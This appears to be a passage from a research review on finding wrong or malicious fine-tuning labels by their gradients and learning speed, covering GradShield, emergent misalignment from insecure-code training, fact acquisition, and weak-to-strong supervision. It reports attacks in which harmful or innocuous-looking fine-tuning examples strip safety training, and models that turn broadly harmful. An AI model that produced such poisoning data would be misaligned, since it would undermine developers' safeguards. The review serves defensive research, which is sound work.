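Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, wanted to protect companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They start with a harmful request and define a safety score S as the model's raw score for beginning its response with "I", as in many refusals, minus its raw score for "Sure". Ignoring adjustments by the optimiser, an example's harmfulness is

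harmfulness(z) = g(z) · (gradient of S)

A training step moves the weights against g(z), so a positive value means the step would lower the safety score. A single harmful request and the model from before fine-tuning were enough to compute useful scores. Computing them takes about as much computation as one epoch of training.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Without filtering, attacks on the model succeeded 98% of the time. Removing the examples with high harmfulness scores reduced that to 1%. They also tested another set of 100 examples that did not look harmful but still weakened the model's safety training. Filtering these by score reduced the success rate from 75% to 1%, while filtering with Llama Guard, which classifies text by its content, reduced it only to 53%.

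In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that had undergone this training and collected their harmful answers to questions that weren't about code. They then measured how well the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 similar but secure code examples aligned with the gradients of those answers.

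The insecure examples aligned better on average. The AUC for telling them apart from the secure ones was 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen. Before the insecure-code training, it was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so the signal was absent or very weak when a developer would want to filter the data. It also didn't transfer reliably between models. When Reddy and colleagues computed Qwen's gradients on Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure code usually looked more suspicious than the insecure code.

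A more general version of the filter did work when applied before training. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by their alignment with unsafe responses. The scoring took an hour on eight GPUs. Removing the top 20% reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 47.7% to 37.0% for a small Qwen model, from 38.0% to 30.3% for a Llama model, and from 48.3% to 41.3% for an Olmo model.

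The removed examples included a friendly reply to "hi" and a refusal to help with a crime, neither of which has a wrong label. The method might also miss a false label that has no effect on safety, such as one about a bus manufacturer. A safety set is therefore not a reliable way to find an overseer's factual errors, though it might help catch an overseer who is trying to make the model unsafe.

### Correct labels with suspicious gradients

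Correct labels on rare subjects can look suspicious because few other examples support them. When Chen and colleagues combined four datasets, their method gave too little weight to the smallest one, which made up 5% of the data. Comparing examples only with others from the same source fixed this. They also warn that the method could filter out minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints. Duplicated false labels can look correct, because copies in the same batch would support one another.

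Answer length also affects gradients when the training code averages the loss over tokens. If the tokens' gradients were unrelated and equally large, a 16-token answer would have half the gradient norm of a 4-token answer, so a ranking by norm or dot product could favour short answers. In Reddy and colleagues' filtered dataset, the removed examples were at least 20% shorter than the others in six of the eleven main subsets and 11% longer in one.

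Cosines remove the effect of the norm, but a shared answer format can still hide a conflict. Suppose two gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first component comes from the format of the answer and the second from its content. The content components are opposite, but the cosine is 0.8. Subtracting the average gradient, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Subtracting the mean can also create conflicts. If we pool two groups of examples and subtract their overall average gradient, the two groups' averages will always point in opposite directions, even if the original gradients were quite similar. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) gave a Qwen model identical pieces of insecure code as answers to two kinds of prompt, only one of which explained that the code was for educational purposes. After Giordani subtracted the mean, gradients from different kinds of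 prompt were often unrelated or opposed. If the mean covered both kinds, the subtraction guaranteed some of that opposition. The experiment still suggests that a label's gradient depends on the wording of the question as well as on the answer.

Even correct labels can produce large, strongly opposed gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for the images whose loss rose or fell most in a single step. They found pairs of groups that share a prominent feature but have different labels. For example, most images with a blue sky show a plane, but some show something else. A step that strengthens the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second by a similar amount.

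These images had much larger gradients than randomly chosen ones, and their losses swung up and down as the network overcorrected in one direction and then the other. The same pattern appeared in language models. In one pair of groups, a colon was followed by "the" in one group and by a new line in the other, both of which are common in ordinary text.

Fine-tuning could produce similar pairs. The correct label is "BMW" for a question about the B58 engine and "Volvo" for one about the B58 bus, but a model that relies heavily on the name "B58" would get opposing gradients from them. If the losses swing, the label that looks worse at one checkpoint may look better at the next. Averaging over checkpoints would smooth out the swings, but the gradients would still oppose each other, so when rechecking a flagged label it helps to also look at the examples that oppose it most strongly.

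## Unknown facts and contradicted facts in language models

Most of the networks in the experiments above favoured no answer before training. A direct test of whether contradiction slows learning needs a pretrained model, a measure of the answers it already favours, and a record of how quickly it learns each label. Some studies of factual questions have most of these, but they often don't distinguish labels that contradict the model's existing answers from labels on subjects it has learned nothing about.

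### Labels that a model never produces

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized language model from Google. They used questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. With each prompt they recorded the model's greedy answer, which it forms by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions by how many of these 170 answers matched the label:

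| Category | Answers that match the label | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answers, at least one sampled answer | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
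| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown ones. They trained for 50 epochs and measured accuracy on a separate development set after each one. Accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the labels in the three known categories but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned all the labels. The model learned known labels faster than unknown ones in every mixture, and runs with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower supported the same conclusions.

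In three epochs, then, a model might not learn most of the unknown labels. Howard and Whitaker, by contrast, saw a model memorise questions after one or two exposures. The number of epochs needed depends on the model and the learning rate, so it only makes sense to compare labels within a single run.

The model learned the unknown labels slowly, even though they came from Wikidata and were presumably nearly all correct. Someone who rechecked every label the model had not learned by the time its performance on the development set peaked would have spent most of their time on correct answers.

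*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests why models learn the known labels first. It uses only the two extremes of the same categories, and treats learning the known labels as adapting to the task's format, since the model already has the facts. The facts are also unrelated to one another, so learning a state's capital doesn't help with a question about a book's language. A single change in how the model responds can therefore fit many known labels at once, while each unknown label needs its own change. This is the difference described earlier between gradients that examples share and gradients that they don't, and it doesn't require any label to contradict what the model believes.

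A second explanation is that labels differ in how probable the model finds them before fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied how fast a model learns to match medical terms to their identification codes. The model learned terms more accurately when it already weakly associated them with the right code. For these terms, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen an existing association. For the others, the model starts with its probability spread over many codes and has to find the right one gradually. This would explain why models learn novel labels slowly, but it would not apply in the same way when the model already strongly favors one different answer.

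### Two kinds of unknown label

The four categories record how often the model gives the labelled answer, but not which other answers it gives. Its answers for Benedict included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so no single answer seems to have dominated, and the label "Hubbard County" is close to novel. But if the model had given the same wrong answer all 170 times, the question would have been in the same category.

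If PaLM gave the Volvo B58 answers the same probabilities as Gemma did, the label "Volvo" would almost certainly count as unknown, even though the model would strongly favour "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If we treat each answer as a single choice, "BMW" would make up over 90% of the samples and "Volvo" about one in 4,000. The chance of seeing "Volvo" even once in 160 samples would then be about 4%.

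Some contradicted labels also count as known. The model's greedy answers for Scott McGrew included "film director" and "actor", but it occasionally sampled "journalist", so the question counted as WeaklyKnown.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. If both the person and the answer are invented, the experiment misses the more common situation in which a model has heard of someone but doesn't know a particular fact about them. If the person is real and only the answer is invented, the label may contradict something the model knows. In their example, the label gives London as Barack Obama's birthplace. They avoided such labels because they wanted to study new knowledge.

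As a result, when a label in their data contradicts what the model believes, the label should nearly always be right. Their results provide very little evidence about false labels that contradict true beliefs, which are the ones a mistaken or dishonest overseer would introduce.

The model also agrees with the label on some facts classed as unknown. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly. Of 100 non-matching answers they examined, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the label, and four were more or less specific than it. But the model can't have known many of the facts classed as unknown, because even after fine-tuning it answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

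The 170 answers could be used to separate the two kinds of unknown label by counting how often the most common wrong answer to each question appears. A high count would suggest a contradicted label, and a low count a novel one. If labels with high counts took longer to learn than those with low counts, that would be evidence that contradiction slows learning beyond the effect of novelty. Gekhman and colleagues did not report this comparison.

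Using invented people would not guarantee novelty, either. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on made-up biographies, which gave details such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. They then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. A model that knew nothing about a person would do best by predicting each university in proportion to how common it is. If there were 50 equally common universities, its average loss would be ln 50, or about 3.9. The trained models did worse than this baseline because they confidently gave wrong answers about people they had never encountered.

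This overconfidence appeared as soon as the models began to learn facts about individual people, and it made new people harder to learn. A label about Sylvan Myrthil could therefore also conflict with a wrong answer the model already favours, even though no training text mentioned him. The models were less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so confidence might still partly separate a guess from something the model has learned. But developers would have to measure confidence for each question, since a model may favour an answer even when the name is unfamiliar.

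### Novel and contradicting facts compared

Clemente and colleagues compared the speeds directly. Their facts came mainly from CounterFact, a dataset of about 17,000 statements with true and false versions. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in stages:

1. Train the model on 2,000 facts.
2. Train it on 1,000 new facts that don't contradict the first set.
3. Train it on 1,000 facts that contradict those from the second stage.
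4. Test how well it has learned the latest facts and how many of the original 2,000 it still gets right.

In this comparison, full fine-tuning took twice as long for contradicting facts as for unknown ones. Clemente and colleagues mention this in a footnote, without learning curves or separate figures for the three models. They also tried LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact, and the models learned fewer of the contradicting ones. This somewhat supports the difference in speed, since it doesn't depend on deciding when training has finished.

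Besides contradiction, the stages differed in how much fine-tuning the model had already been through. The two earlier rounds could have made any facts in the third stage harder to learn. Training another copy of the model on a third set of non-contradicting facts would have tested this. The models may also have learned some of the non-contradicting facts in pretraining, because many CounterFact statements are true. This probably mattered little for GPT-2 Small, from which the researchers could extract only about 600 known facts, but GPT-J is much larger and may have known more.

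The contradicted beliefs were also unusual, because the researchers had only just taught them to the model. Training a model until it reliably gives one answer can leave every alternative with a tiny probability. In the two-answer equation used earlier, a label that starts at a probability of 0.0001 takes 20.4 units of time to reach 0.9, twice the 10.2 units for a label that starts at 0.5. So a very low starting probability could explain the reported factor of two, even if the model's other knowledge did not slow learning further. The match may be a coincidence, since novel labels on open-ended questions usually start well below 0.5.

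A belief from pretraining could behave differently from the facts in these experiments, which were short statements that the model had learned in a few epochs. The belief may have appeared in the pretraining data in many wordings and alongside many related facts. This might make it harder to displace, or it might leave the model less certain of any exact wording and so make a new label easier to learn. We can't tell which from these experiments.

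### Recognising contradictions before training

Clemente and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could sort facts into familiar, novel and contradicting without updating the language model's weights. They ran each statement through GPT-2 Small, computed its gradient, and summarised each layer's activations and gradients by their mean, spread, minimum, maximum and quartiles. A standard classifier trained on these summaries was right 94.7% of the time for the pretrained model and 99.5% of the time for a version fine-tuned on the 1,000 familiar facts. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

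The model's output probabilities did even better on the pretrained model:

| Information given to the classifier | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the statement's own last tokens | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Those, plus the top 100 predictions and the overall distribution | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Activations and gradients | 94.7% | 99.5% |

The first row uses only four numbers per statement, all closely related to the statement's starting loss. Adding information about the other possible answers raised the accuracy from 85.2% to 98.3%. This fits the earlier point that the loss alone doesn't distinguish contradicted facts from unknown ones.

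If the classifier works in practice, developers can check whether a label contradicts what the model believes without measuring how quickly the model learns it. But the test was probably too easy. The novel statements contained invented names and places, such as the Floating Academia of Zephyria, so the classifier might have learned to recognise strange words. Correct labels about real but obscure people would be a harder and more useful test.

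It is also unclear how many of the contradicting statements contradicted something the model believed. For the pretrained model, the researchers used only 600 familiar facts because they couldn't extract more, but they describe using 1,000 contradicting statements. If each of those statements came from a different fact, at least 400 contradicted facts that GPT-2 had not been shown to know. The classifier may then have partly learned to recognise false versions of CounterFact statements, regardless of what the model believed.

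### Damage to other knowledge

Forgetting unrelated facts might also be a sign that a model has learned a contradicting one. Clemente and colleagues found that after GPT-2 Small learned 1,000 non-contradicting facts through ordinary fine-tuning, it still got about 93% of the original 2,000 facts right. After it learned 1,000 contradicting facts, it got only 18.2% of them right, even though they were unrelated to the contradictions. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also had substantial losses.

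Updating only neurons that earlier training had used little was meant to limit the damage to the original facts. With ten contradicting facts and 8,000 such neurons, GPT-2 Small kept 90.9% of the original facts but learned only 2% of the contradictions. Updating the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients for the new facts let it learn 98.8% of them, but its accuracy on the original facts fell to 59.6%.

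More contradictions did not always do more damage. Under full fine-tuning, accuracy on the original facts fell to 23.8% after 100 contradictions, but to 10.7% after ten. Repeatedly training every weight on ten short statements could harm a model regardless of their content. The researchers tested these small sets only with contradicting facts, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from the contradiction.

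Novel facts can be destructive as well. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM on one category of question at a time and tested it on other questions, both at the best epoch and after 50 epochs:

| Category used for training | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
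| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on unknown facts for 50 epochs made the model fail on nearly half of the questions that it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Most of this happened late, as the model fitted the unknown labels. Across their mixed datasets, Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

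test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted / all examples)

If half the training set is known and half is unknown, fitting all the known labels would add about 3.7 percentage points and fitting all the unknown ones would subtract about 4.2. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on question types that weren't in the training set.

Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar loss when they fine-tuned their small models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models forgot much of what they knew about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this loss. Damage to other knowledge therefore suggests that a model is learning something it didn't already know, but doesn't reliably show that the new information contradicts what it knew. The damage also reflects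 a whole training run, so developers couldn't trace it to a particular label unless they tested labels in small groups.

### Contradictions that last

A language model can retain a contradicted label long after training on it stops, which suggests that the model represents the label more than weakly. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted false statements into the fine-tuning data of PaLM-8B, then removed them and continued training on ordinary instructions. The model retained simple falsehoods from CounterFact, each inserted 100 times, for thousands of steps.

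They then wrote five more elaborate passages that conflict with common knowledge. In one, mammals come from Uranus and arrived on Earth 79 million years ago in a space toilet. Each passage had about 200 paraphrases, a mundane version that used the same keywords sensibly, and a version with its words jumbled. They measured retention by how often the model predicted the keywords correctly. The model retained the conflicting passages for 10,000 steps or more after they were removed from the training data, and forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner.

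The model needed little exposure to learn the conflicting passages. When one appeared every 1,200 steps, the model retained what it learned from one appearance until the next and eventually predicted all the passage's keywords. It saw the passage only about ten times in runs of 10,000 to 15,000 steps. Sun and colleagues did not compare how quickly the model learned the three versions, but their results make it hard to argue that a strong conflict with common knowledge always requires long training.

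The passages may have lasted because little in the later data counteracted them. The weight changes from the false passages were almost perpendicular to those from the instruction data, with a cosine of 0.003, while two successive blocks of ten appearances of a false passage produced changes with a cosine of 0.88. Second-split forgetting needs later training on similar examples with correct labels, but the instruction data contained few statements about where mammals come from. The cosine comparison covered only the conflicting passages, so it doesn't explain why the mundane versions faded faster.

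The sample was only five passages, and they were bizarre as well as false. A model probably doesn't favour any particular alternative to "toilet" in a sentence about mammals travelling from Uranus, so many of the keywords tested novelty as much as contradiction. Results could differ for plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong date or manufacturer.

The passages also affected unrelated answers. After learning the passage about mammals, the model used "79" when asked about their running speed and the distance they travelled. The mundane and jumbled versions had much less of this effect. It might therefore help to identify a suspect label by testing whether its answer starts to appear in response to other questions, although Sun and colleagues didn't use the effect this way.

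### Revising general knowledge

How quickly a model learns a label might depend on how strongly it holds the belief that the label contradicts. Philosophers who follow W. V. Quine picture knowledge as a web, with general principles near the centre and particular observations at the edge. People usually give up a belief at the edge before one at the centre, because more of their other beliefs depend on the central ones. If language models revised their beliefs in the same way, a label that contradicted general knowledge should take longer to learn than one that contradicted an isolated fact.

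In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on three kinds of statement. Some directly denied specific facts, and others denied general scientific facts, such as that sharks live in oceans. The rest reported an observation that conflicted with a general fact, such as a shark living in a freshwater lake. During training, Kim and Thorne measured how often the model classified the original fact as false.

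Direct denials changed GPT-2's answers about general facts more often than its answers about specific facts in the early epochs, and eventually changed both equally often. General knowledge was therefore no harder to revise than specific knowledge, and may have been easier. But the conflicting observations had not changed the model's answers about general facts after five epochs. This may show only that GPT-2 failed to connect the observations with the general facts.

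The experiment compared two kinds of contradiction and included no novel facts, so it can't show whether contradiction itself slows learning. Training on many denials might also make a model more likely to answer "false" to any statement. If so, some of the apparent revisions would reflect that general tendency. Asking the model about facts that the training had not denied would help measure it. Even so, the results give no reason to expect a longer delay when an overseer's label contradicts something basic.

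*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found more resistance on a different task, reasoning from premises given in a prompt. When the premises added new information, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90%. When they contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. Models may have trouble setting aside their own knowledge to follow a premise, but that is a different problem from learning to give a particular label.

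### What speed can separate

Newer models also learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and repeated their main experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They invented 3,000 people and used further pretraining to teach the model facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about both known and unknown people. They normally fine-tuned for three epochs, but the model needed about 20 to learn most of the answers about unknown people. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also describes slow learning of new facts as a common finding. It adds that models begin to recognise a fact and to recall it at different points in training, so the measured learning time can depend on whether researchers test recognition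 or recall.

These studies, like Gekhman and colleagues', divide facts by whether the model already has the correct answer. They support using learning speed to separate labels that agree with the model from labels that don't. They don't repeat Clemente and colleagues' comparison between novel and contradicting facts, so they can't show whether the factor of two holds for models from 2025 and 2026.

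Learning speed therefore seems able to distinguish labels that agree with what a model believes from labels that contradict it or are new to it, but there is only weak evidence that it can distinguish the last two from each other. Even a twofold difference between group averages would not be enough to classify individual labels if learning times varied widely within each group.

The design that Dang and colleagues used could provide a much better test with one more group of labels. Researchers could change the university or main subject of study of some people the model already knows about, then train it on these contradicted labels at the same time as agreeing labels about other known people and novel labels about unknown ones. All the questions would have the same format and the same 50 possible answers. Some of the invented people appeared in only five paraphrased biographies and others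 in up to 50. Researchers could also vary this number for the contradicted group to measure whether a stronger belief causes a longer delay. They would still need to check what the model guesses about the unknown people, for the reason that Zucchet and colleagues found.

Researchers can't use invented people to test whether a model learns corrections faster than falsehoods, because nothing outside the training text determines which university an invented person attended. They could instead use real questions. For questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, they would train it on the right one, and for questions it consistently gets right, they would train it on a wrong one. If the model gave both kinds of label the same probability before training and still learned the corrections faster, learning speed would be some evidence of whether the overseer or the model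 is right. If it learned both equally fast, slow learning would show only that the overseer and the model disagree.

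## Overseers whose errors follow a pattern

Overseers often make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, for example by rating longer answers as better, and a dishonest overseer could do so deliberately. Unlike an isolated wrong label about one actress or one bus, such a rule can be learned from many examples at once, so a model may fit these systematic errors early. If it does, learning speed won't reveal them.

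### Wrong labels that support one another

The equation for similar examples shows why the pattern matters. Suppose the correct answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions is "no", but an overseer labels 20 of them "yes". Every label starts at a probability of 0.5, and K is again 1 between an example and itself.

If the errors are random, the mislabelled questions are no more similar to each other than to the rest. Let K be 0.3 between any two different questions. A wrong label then gets a push of 0.5 from its own example and 19 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.85 from the other wrong labels. The correct labels push against it with 80 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12, so its probability falls at first.

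Now suppose the overseer mislabels the 20 longest questions, and the network represents length strongly. Let K be 0.6 between two long questions and 0.1 between a long one and a short one. For each wrong label, the other wrong labels contribute 19 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 5.7, and the correct ones contribute 80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4 in the opposite direction, so the probability of each wrong label rises from the first step.

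The overseer is wrong 20% of the time in both cases. When the errors are random, most questions that resemble a mislabelled one have correct labels. In the second case, all the long questions have wrong labels, so the network learns "long questions get a yes" as part of the task. This is probably also why the area under the margin missed many errors when much of each class had the same wrong label.

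### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as overseers of larger ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the results. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. To measure how far a student surpassed its overseer, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels and calculated

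gap recovered = (student's accuracy − overseer's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − overseer's accuracy)

If the overseer is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered a third of the gap. A student that perfectly imitated its overseer would recover none. In practice, nearly all the students did better than their overseers. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language classification tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

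In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed which labels were wrong:

| Kind of error | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | The small model's own mistakes |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | Those on the longest inputs |
| Shortest prompt | Those on the shortest inputs |
| Strong model unsure | Those on which a strong model is least confident |
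| Strong model sure | Those that a strong model most confidently gets right |

The last kind is the closest to an overseer who contradicts what the student believes. It isn't quite the same, because the strong model's confidence was measured after it was fine-tuned on correct labels.

Both the students' performance and the way their agreement with the overseer changed during training varied greatly with the kind of error. Students trained on a weak model's mistakes often gave better answers than their labels for a while, then began to reproduce the mistakes. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students began to reproduce them much sooner. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training and never learned to reproduce them.

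Despite that last result, a student could still memorise random errors in its own training set given enough epochs, as image networks do. Burns and colleagues generally measured agreement on test questions, where nothing about a question can predict a random error. Learning speed should reveal random errors most easily, but these do relatively little harm. The errors that a student will repeat on new questions are harder to detect this way because it learns them soonest.

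A simpler experiment compares systematic and random errors more directly. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The overseer could use only some of the features in the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the overseer's answers exactly. Students did little better than their overseers. When the labels instead contained random errors at the same rate, students became much more accurate than their labels.

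Burns and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels from an overseer that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the overseer had been without the added errors, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

### The period before the errors are learned

While a student is still more accurate than its labels, its disagreements with the overseer help identify the wrong labels. But it is hard to know when this period ends. On the language tasks, stopping when students were most accurate recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point required correct labels. Choosing the stopping point with the overseer's labels recovered 10 points less than stopping at the best point, losing most of the benefit.

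The period can also be short. On the chatbot preference data, when the student was much stronger than the overseer, accuracy often began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorising individual labels. It was learning to predict the overseer's mistakes on new examples. This weakens the case for watching for labels whose loss rises during the first epoch before the model trains on them. If the overseer's errors follow a rule, the loss on wrong labels the model hasn't yet trained on would fall as it learned the rule.

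Larger students agreed with their overseers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying further by adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest overseer and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

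However, these students may have copied little because small language models are hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues tested easy imitation by writing the overseer's label into every prompt, in a sentence beginning "I think this is". Students then recovered on average only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the added confidence term, they recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. A student that copies its answer from the prompt fits wrong labels as easily as correct ones, so its learning times probably wouldn't help identify the wrong ones.

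A strong model overseen by people may be closer to this case than to the main experiments. Burns and colleagues expect very capable models to be good at predicting human judgements, which are common in pretraining text. Christiano and colleagues feared such a model would act as a "human simulator". The largest student in these experiments was GPT-4, and its overseers were smaller models from the same family. The finding that larger students copy their overseers less may therefore not extend to today's much stronger models with human overseers.

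### Do models favour consistency over truth?

The students in these experiments had learned a lot from pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether truth has any advantage without that prior knowledge. He trained networks from scratch on text in which 5,000 mathematical problems each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule.

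The experiment was based on the idea that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A model can store a false rule once and apply it everywhere, but it has to store random errors separately. If training favours whatever compresses well, it should filter out random errors but not a consistent false rule.

Testing this requires a careful measure of what the model prefers. The usual method is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. But suppose an error can take 12 forms. A model that only reproduces how often it has seen each kind of solution gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. It wins every comparison without preferring the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

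share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduces frequencies now scores 50%. The two measures give very different pictures:

| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
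| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

(The last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.)

Only the largest of these models clearly favoured correct solutions over random errors, and by 9 points rather than the 37 that the comparisons suggest. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models also assign probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. Even one trained on a similar corpus with no false rule gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability. When the errors followed a single false rule, no model clearly favoured either the correct solutions or the errors.

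The models followed the false rule when it was more common than the truth. They preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. These comparisons are fair because the rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors did not have this effect. When each correct solution appeared alongside four different random errors, it made up only 20% of the text but still got 36.1% of the probability.

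The evidence for the compression explanation is weaker. Krestnikov gave models a false rule for multiplication that added a number from a fixed table to the right answer, and varied the table from 1 entry to 64. A longer table takes more space to store, so models should have filtered out its errors more strongly. But at 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6% with 1 entry, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false rule, and now treats compression as a motivation for the work, not a mechanism he has measured.

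The correct solution's share did depend on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was about 55 to 57% when the error was chosen at random, and about 43 to 45% when one visible digit in the problem determined the error. Even in the second case, the 474-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 65.1% of the probability when the only alternative was the error that the training text would have used. So the models had not come to prefer the falsehood, and the lower share could mean that they were less sure of the correct answer.

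These results don't show that models favour consistency over truth, because the correct solutions were consistent too, since they followed the rules of arithmetic. When truth and falsehood were equally regular and equally common, the models split their probability about evenly, and in the one-entry table a consistent false rule did slightly worse than the correct one. Testing the claim would require comparing a regular falsehood with truths that follow no learnable pattern, such as people's birthplaces. Krestnikov came closest to this with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced each name consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan". The models preferred the original paragraph in 46 to 49% of comparisons, again close to an even split.

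The main limitation for detecting wrong labels is that Krestnikov compared models after training and didn't measure how quickly they learned each solution. His models also had no earlier beliefs for the false rule to contradict. A pretrained model that could already do arithmetic might take longer to learn the same rule.

### Does tolerance of label noise extend to human error?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether results from experiments with noisy labels apply to mistakes made by people. Optimists point out that Baygorrea and Gomes found networks can learn to recognise digits when 80% of their labels are wrong. They argue that if networks are that robust, biases in human ratings should make a model somewhat worse, but not dangerous. They add that larger student models copied fewer of their overseers' mistakes.

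Pessimists reply that the correct label was still the most common one in those experiments. Suppose an overseer labels 20% of the 1s as 7s. A network that learns these frequencies gives "1" a probability of about 80% and still answers correctly. If the overseer labels 60% of the 1s as 7s, the network learns to answer "7". In one image experiment, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. On some questions, most people make the same mistake, so the best prediction of their labels is the wrong answer.

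Accuracy in that experiment began to fall while correct labels were still in the majority, so which labels are in the majority can't fully explain the result. The early fall may have happened because noisy labels leave the network with less useful data. Optimists can cite it as a partial answer, but it hardly helps their case, because it means networks are less robust than the majority explanation predicts.

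Both sides also cite the students trained by weak overseers. One pessimist estimated from the published graphs that the overseer was right on about 60% of questions, and that the student agreed with it on 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Each question had only two possible answers, so the student got 6% of all questions wrong by disagreeing with a correct overseer (0.6 × 0.1) and 28% wrong by agreeing with a mistaken one (0.4 × 0.7). On this reading, the student copied most of its errors from the overseer.

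However, questions that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a large one, so the student would have got some of those questions wrong even with correct labels. This makes the 28% an upper limit on the effect of copying. The relevant comparison is with the same student trained on correct labels, where the gap recovered ranged from about 10% on chatbot preferences to over 50% on the language tasks.

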